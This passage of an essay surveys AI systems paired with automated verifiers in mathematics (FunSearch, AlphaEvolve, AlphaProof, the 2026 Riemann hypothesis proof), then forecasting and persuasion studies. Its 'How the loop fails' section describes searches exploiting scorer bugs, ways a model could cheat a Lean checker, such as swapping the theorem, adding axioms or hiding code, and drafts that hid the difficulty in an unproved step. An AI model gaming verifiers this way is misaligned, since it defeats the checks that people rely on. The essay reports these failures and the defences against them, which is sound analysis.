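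The distinction makes little difference to the harm an attack can do. If HAWK had been in use, the attack's reliance on familiar ideas would not have made users any safer, and many organisations can afford $100,000. The distinction matters more for oversight. People can in principle follow the kinds of steps a human would take, and experts confirmed both of Anthropic's attacks. But the AES attack took about a billion tokens to develop, and checking the finished method took several times as long as finding it.

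An ability that depends on long search is also easier to control, because every use costs money and a developer can limit it by limiting computation. That protection weakens as computation gets cheaper, and it could disappear if developers train the next model to give the results of the search directly, as in Cotton-Barratt's loop.

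## Language models paired with automated verifiers

A system can build on the results of a search in two ways. It can put the best ones back into the model's prompt and ask for something better, or it can train the model on them. The loop is much the same either way:

1. The model proposes an answer, usually a piece of code or a proof.
2. A verifier checks the answer and, where possible, gives it a score.
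3. The best proposals go back into the prompt or the training data.

The language model proposes plausible changes. Random changes to a program usually break it, but a model that has learned from a lot of human code can make changes that run and occasionally help. The verifier adds information that doesn't depend on human opinion. If the model finds a denser way to pack spheres, the score rises even if every expert thought the old packing was the best possible.

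Scoring partial progress helps for the same reason that checking a proof after each step does. Suppose a new record needs ten separate improvements to a program, and the model proposes each one once in 100 tries. A single attempt has about one chance in 10²⁰ of containing all ten, but a system that keeps each improvement it finds needs at most about 1,000 tries on average.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early system of this kind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In two dimensions, the problem is to choose as many points as possible from a three-by-three grid without choosing three in a line, where a line can leave one edge and come back at the opposite one. The answer is four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too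 many possible sets to try them all. But a computer can easily check any one set. Each pair of points lies on exactly one line, which contains one other point, so the computer only has to check whether that third point is also in the set. For a set of 512 points, it does this for 130,816 pairs.

The researchers wrote most of the program, which adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, and each function's score was the size of the resulting set. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, with the better one last, and the model wrote the next in the series. With about a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

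FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast the largest set grows with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and used it to raise the bound further. Mathematicians already knew the largest possible set in up to six dimensions, so FunSearch could not improve on those results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe only a handful of problems, so their results are a poor guide to how often such a search fails.

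### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of code at a time. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite programs hundreds of lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions, and that it does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch did not.

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and their scores. For each attempt, it picks one program to change and adds others to the prompt as inspiration. The language models' weights stay fixed, so whatever the system learns during a run is stored in the programs. In a test where the models improved the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

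For many problems, the programs search for a solution instead of describing one directly. Each program starts with the best solution so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Calling a language model is slow and expensive, but a search program it has written can test millions of candidates cheaply.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that uses complex numbers and takes 48. A program can split large matrices into blocks and use the method again on each block, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices with about a million rows and columns, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. An online catalogue at the University of Lille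 includes a later version that doesn't need complex numbers.

| Problem | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix | 93 | 90 |
| Multiplications for two 3×3 matrices | 23 | 23 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

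Besides their work on matrices, Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It beat the best known result on about 20% of them, matched it on about 75% and fell short on the rest. Many of the results it matched are probably the best possible.

Most of the improvements were small. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They thought experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements. They considered it good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to find, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. That judgement predates the mathematical results of 2026.

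The method also works on some engineering problems. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a program that helps train its Gemini models, scoring candidates by their measured running time. The new version was 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton gave as an example of learning from experience, changes the model itself. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it to copy steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. After that, it learned from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero did, with Lean checking the proofs. Each step in a proof lowered the reward by one point, so training favoured short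 proofs.

A system that learns to prove theorems needs many different problems to start from, whereas a game of Go always starts from an empty board. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so the researchers had a language model turn about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were probably wrong, but this did little harm because the system could still practise on a mistranslated statement, and Lean could still check its proof or disproof.

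This training improved the network beyond what more search alone could achieve. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a small search of 300 simulations. Versions from earlier in training couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. It took days, far longer than contestants get. Like the AIME scores, this result didn't exceed what people had already achieved.

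AlphaProof has since helped to establish new results. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the goal is to find the smallest set of points in a p × p × p grid, with edges that wrap around, that contains a line in every direction. The best known bound was p³/4 + 7p²/8 plus an unspecified multiple of p. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found sets with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. Another DeepMind system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into one that Lean could check. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

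### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines AlphaProof with a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system starts with a theorem in Lean that has the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder, so the model can write an outline and then fill in the gaps. Lean reports any errors after each edit, and the model can call AlphaProof to fill a gap. The proof is complete when no "sorry" is left.

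The researchers ran the system on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It settled nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the failures.

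One of the nine problems had been open since 1996. It concerns the numbers that can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the numbers that can be written that way in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each list make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far you count. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't, using the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4.

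The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* notes that nine out of 353, or 2.5%, is close to the success rate of one or two percent that Tao had estimated for AI on Erdős problems. Progress since then has been fast. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave general language models a few simple tools and up to $50 for each of the same 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost per success. Resolving these conjectures is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than solving Erdős problems, because most had probably received little attention. For almost half of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no references.

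Lean makes a large difference because language models produce so many wrong proofs. Without a formal checker, only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were meaningfully correct, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

### How the loop fails

A search will exploit any flaw in the scorer that raises the score. Suppose one proposal in a million triggers a bug that gives it a perfect score. Someone who asks for a few answers will almost certainly not trigger the bug, but a search with a million samples has a 63% chance of doing so. If it does, the search treats the faulty answer as the best so far and builds on it.

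Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve get high scores with invalid solutions. Some problems ask for a function that is never negative, but a computer can't test every point, so the scorer tests a finite number of them. A program can then get a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points.

A model could also cheat a proof checker by swapping the theorem for an easier one, redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or hiding code that runs while Lean processes the proof. To guard against this, Adamczewski took only the text of each proof out of the model's workspace, compiled it in isolation and compared the theorem with a clean copy. When he rechecked Claude's proofs with a different program, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because five of the conjectures had an unusual defect in their Lean statements.

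A system can also correctly prove the wrong statement. The problem about sums originally asked about "density" without specifying which kind. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers in the set settles on a single value, so a set can lack a positive natural density just because its share keeps fluctuating. The wording now specifies lower density, and the system solved that version too.

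Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample was correct. To catch such mistakes in the OEIS conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues made the system prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. Many other kinds of statements have no equally simple test.

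A verifier also cannot check whether a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 397, one of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro was reported to have solved in January 2026. The problem had already appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team.

Problems with no partial credit are hard for a different reason. If the score changes only when all ten improvements in the earlier example are in place, the system again has one chance in 10²⁰ of success. Georgiev and colleagues faced this difficulty when searching for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so they scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful.

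Lean can't score incomplete proofs this way, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper language model compare and rank drafts. This brought back the kind of fallible judgement that a verifier is supposed to replace. On problems the system failed to solve, the top-ranked drafts often put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other drafts relied on supposedly established results that didn't exist. Lean kept these drafts from passing as proofs, but it couldn't guide the search towards better ones.

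### Where human data still matters

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. When a sound verifier is also practical to run thousands of times, human data determines where the search starts but doesn't limit what it can find. FunSearch is the simplest example. It found a cap set of 512 points, although the text and code its language model had learned from contained none of that size and the model's weights never changed. The new information came from running and scoring the model's proposals.

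The underlying model still matters a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve all nine Erdős problems with only feedback from Lean, although it cost more on the hardest ones. Smaller Gemini models failed on all nine, and so did AlphaProof on its own.

People's knowledge also helps during the search. On one problem about small sets of points, AlphaEvolve's results were much worse than the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found sets of about that size. Georgiev and colleagues say AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

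More human text doesn't always help, however. Adamczewski gave the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult, and they resolved no more conjectures than before. Each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture raised the share they resolved by roughly ten percentage points. At $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100. If that trend continued, reaching 74% would take $200,000 per conjecture. That is a serious practical limit, but it comes from the cost of searching and has no particular connection to how good people are at mathematics.

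## The mathematical results of 2026

Systems such as AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof mostly extended known mathematical results in small steps, but the steps became much larger during 2026. In January, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could handle problems at about contest level, as Alberto recalls in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By late November, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

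### From May to November

According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof in the title came exactly six months after the first well-known result. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can give five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, the best arrangement anyone had found was a kind of grid, in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, but the model found arrangements that beat the grid by a factor that grows like a power of n.

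On 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, took about an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old claim about networks. Ten days later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by the company's model Fable. According to the conjecture, a map made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches each small region, is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

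Fable's three-dimensional map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere but sends several points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the example fits in a single social media post and that the two-dimensional case is still open. Anyone can check the example with routine algebra, but Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it.

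OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, that OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question in September, using 10,000 agents to find a case in which the equations of fluid flow break down. A language model also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had long been unable to find.

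On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

The solutions go beyond the human record, because no person had solved these problems. They also came much sooner than most people expected. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

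The October release gives some idea of how often such attempts fail. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them. No mathematician has time to try 4,000 open problems, so even at that rate a model can produce more results than any person could.

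### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The most important October result was about the Riemann zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from some that are easy to find, all of the zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that none of them exceeds some fixed number θ less than 1.

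A standard formula for the number of primes up to x then has an error of at most about x^θ log x. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If θ is 1/2, the formula is off by at most about 10⁵². If θ were, say, 0.9, it could be off by about 10⁹², which is still less than one part in 100,000 of the total. Many theorems that depend on the Riemann hypothesis need no more accuracy than that. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist, said that the vast majority of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version.

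Mathematicians had long expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. This one didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published after experts had examined the argument for about two weeks. Alexander Dunn, another number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. So even people who knew some of the techniques very well had not seen what they could prove when combined with the other ideas.

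Henry Yuen, who works on the theory of quantum computing, had a similar experience with one of OpenAI's August results. It concerns games for two players who cannot communicate but may share entangled particles. Suppose their best chance of winning one round is 90%. If they played 100 rounds independently, their chance of winning all of them would be about 0.003%, but players who receive all the questions at once can coordinate their answers across rounds. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning every round still shrinks as rounds are added, at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. OpenAI's model proved that it shrinks exponentially.

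In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the new proof starts where his paper left off. The proof adds tricks that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably know, "in some collective fashion". He expected he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

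Alpöge had worked with Claude for months before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's published timeline begins with an argument in OpenAI's release of 6 October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right starting point by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

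The proof developed from a method for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That method proves a limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 roots, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If every solution is a tenfold root, there can be at most 100, because a tenfold root counts ten times. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

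According to Alpöge, Claude proposed imitating repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, describes the next steps. The chain gives an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually break that limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros also come in mirrored pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either. According to the guide, nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit.

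### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

Volunteers first made sure that the code proved the right theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Some of these checkers were written by outside programmers and in different programming languages.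 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Together, these tests cover all the ways of cheating a proof checker described in the previous section.

One of Rubinstein's checks covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 23%. A proof this long would be almost worthless without a program to check it. One expert who had read Alpöge's sketch of the argument told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

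Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Rubinstein used several AI models to help write a guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements in more familiar terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. This version passed the same kinds of checks, so most of the original length evidently came from how the proof was written and not from the mathematics.

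De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that code nobody can follow is not a proof, because a proof should let a mathematician see for herself why a statement is true without trusting anyone else. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) replies in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that proving a theorem and understanding it have become separate, and that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. For the question of whether AI stays near human ability, it matters more that the theorem is true and that nobody had been able to prove it. But until people understand the argument, they can't tell how much of it is new.

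Reading an AI's written explanation may not solve this problem. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written one. Someone who reads the written proof is therefore studying a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

### One prompt or months of guidance

Quanta contrasted OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's long collaboration. The October results show more directly what a model can do by itself. The Riemann proof seems to have needed an expert who could recognise a promising direction, so it shows what such a person and a model can do together. Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in guiding AI and how much from access to better models and more computation.

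OpenAI left much of the checking until after publication. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that only about 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, and that many of them had not yet gone through the full set of tests. Huiberts (2026) complains in *This is normal bad work* that the manuscripts contain serious errors and don't properly credit the ideas they use. She thinks anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. OpenAI left that work to its readers, and several specialists were needed to do it for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

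Alpöge and Claude finished formalising their argument before they announced it. They released the code only four days after the last entry in the timeline, so much of the checking probably happened during the search. That would have helped a lot, because an argument with thousands of steps can't safely build on steps that might be wrong.

### What the companies have not disclosed

None of this shows which stage of training produced the ability. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the October papers. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used an internal model. The companies haven't published how much reinforcement learning these models had, how much of it used Lean, or how many worked solutions by mathematicians were in the training data. According to Alberto, OpenAI and Anthropic have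 spent two years paying mathematicians to write down how they think through problems. If so, the models had better examples to imitate than published papers, which usually leave out failed attempts.

The number of attempts at the Riemann hypothesis is also unknown, but at least one failed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to prove the hypothesis and had instead found a smaller result about the zeta function, which extended earlier mathematicians' ideas.

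*Dumbo Could Already Fly*, an essay about the unit distance result, argues that announcements of AI discoveries need controls. If an older model can find the same proof, the discovery may owe more to prompting and search than to a more capable model. The mathematician Xiao Ma got the disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public. He told it that someone had disproved the conjecture, asked for a few profound ideas and then had it develop one of them. Being told that the conjecture was false was a real advantage, because a mathematician who knows this can stop trying to prove it.

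Yuen's experience suggests the opposite. He tried GPT-5.5 on his problem about a month before OpenAI's model solved it, and GPT-5.5 made little progress. Both are single cases, and a more determined user might have got further with Yuen's problem. The essay also asked why, if the models were so close, they weren't already solving many more problems, and within five months they were.

### Recombination and discovery

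Ruthenis sees all these results as recombination of the human record on a scale no person could manage, and the experts' accounts of the quasi-Riemann and quantum proofs support this view. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. After a first look at the Riemann proof, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. A mathematician quoted by Quanta said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

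An AI system could find proofs that no specialist would have found just by combining known techniques. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques and a good specialist has mastered 50 of them. The specialist can try 19,600 combinations of three techniques, but there are about 166 million across the whole field. Nearly all of those will be useless, so the system also needs the judgement to pick promising ones or a checker to reject the rest.

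The opposing view is that these results end the idea of a human ceiling, because people also make many discoveries by recombining existing ideas. Tao said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. So mathematicians already counted such a connection as a major discovery before AI found one. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" and thinks AI has now overtaken people in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking they do.

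Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes the result harder to explain by selection than the earlier ones, after which one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. With 4,000 attempts, there was plenty of room for that. In June, Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Five months later, he was among the first to check that an AI had helped prove it.

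The selection argument is a good answer to the charge that the problems were picked because they were easy, but it doesn't settle whether the proof contains new concepts. The people who certified the proof say they look forward to explanations of its new ideas, and it may take a long time to learn how new those ideas are. Even if none are new, a system that can solve century-old problems with existing ideas has surpassed both the best individual mathematician and the collective human record, at least on those problems. This rules out a human ceiling on what current methods as a whole can do in mathematics, but it doesn't refute Cotton-Barratt, who forecast a slowdown only for imitation.

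The recombination view still supports a weaker prediction, that progress will slow once the useful combinations of existing ideas run out. But every new theorem adds to the ideas that can be combined. The Riemann proof, for example, developed from an argument that OpenAI's model had produced six weeks earlier.

### The search for high-rank curves

AI has done less well in the race to find unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. A line through two rational points (points with rational coordinates) on the curve generally meets it at a third rational point. For example, the line through (0, 1) and (1, 1) on this curve also passes through (−1, 1). The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points in this way.

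At the start of August, the highest known rank was at least 29. Claude beat this record within days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. On 17 October, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that these AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

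The searches made a known method more productive but did not settle whether ranks can grow forever. A curve of rank 32 doesn't show that one of rank 33 exists, and no list of individual curves could show that ranks have no limit. However, this is weak evidence of a lasting barrier. The Riemann hypothesis was in much the same position before November. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but that had brought nobody close to a proof.

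## Tasks that no verifier can score

The proof checker Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, but no program can verify that a business plan or a choice of research topic is good. If learning from human text still keeps AI near human ability anywhere, it should be on tasks like these, where success takes years to appear or experts disagree about what success is. The evidence is mixed, partly because some tasks that seem impossible to score can be scored by a slow or expensive test.

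### Physics calculations and acceptable code

A calculation in theoretical physics has a definite answer, but the choice of what to calculate doesn't. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. They turned the answers into numbers that are hard to guess and ran each AI agent once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without web search.

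Astra had at first seemed to make several more mistakes. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, so solving them takes accuracy and wide reading more than originality. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at that kind of work.

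The researchers were less impressed by the agents' choice of problems. In their experience, agents rarely switch to a simpler and equally interesting question when the original is too hard. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions, not measurements.

Similarly, a program can test whether code works but not whether it is well designed. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of software projects to judge changes that had passed automated tests. They would have rejected about half. AI agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes and had no chance to respond to feedback.

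*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) proposed a test of whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presented a harder version, for which more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions leave a lot unstated. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one piece of code when a similar piece has the same bug, and a good solution fixes both. Each solution gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, or zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking.

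The best score was 45.5% in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The blocking rule makes these scores look low. If a model meets each blocking criterion 95% of the time, it meets all of them in 70% of tasks with seven blocking criteria and 60% of tasks with ten.

The score also doesn't show that models program worse than people, because Cognition gives no score for human programmers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, and the reviewers often found unusual cases that the merged code handled wrongly. Some code that people wrote and projects accepted would probably fail this test.

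### Forecasting

Forecasts can be tested reliably, but only once the outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (o − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that this rule rewards honesty. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

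ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected a tie in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts.

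Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The people and the newest systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that luck or leakage could still explain the claims of parity. Leakage happens when a model tested on past events finds an article written after the event.

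On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) finds that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than they would have done by repeating that price. After correcting for the number of tests, it finds none that clearly beat the price, and that includes Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A tie between the two on these questions may therefore mean little more than that both stayed close to a price set by many other people.

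Results elsewhere are less favourable to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in May 2026 off-the-shelf models were approaching the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus but were still far behind its professional forecasters. That comparison left out systems built for forecasting.

The best AI forecasters are probably about as good as the best people, and there is no evidence yet that they are far better. This is weak evidence that imitation limits them, because some events are hard to predict. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would average a Brier score of 0.21 (0 is perfect) on events with a 70% chance, so people may already be close to the best possible score.

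### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with an AI or a human persuader for around 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

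The AI systems moved opinion 5.6 points further than the tournament's best performers, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 4.6 points further than the debaters. Even after 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they moved opinion 4.1 points less than it did.

The advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. That made it roughly as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, as we would expect if AI ability were capped at the level of the best individuals. But anyone who uses AI to persuade people can use it at full speed.

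The same was true when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators or politicians might do better than debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly tested arguments about public policy on people in Britain and America. Persuading an official to hand over a password is quite different from temporarily changing someone's view of a policy.

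### Choosing questions and planning ahead

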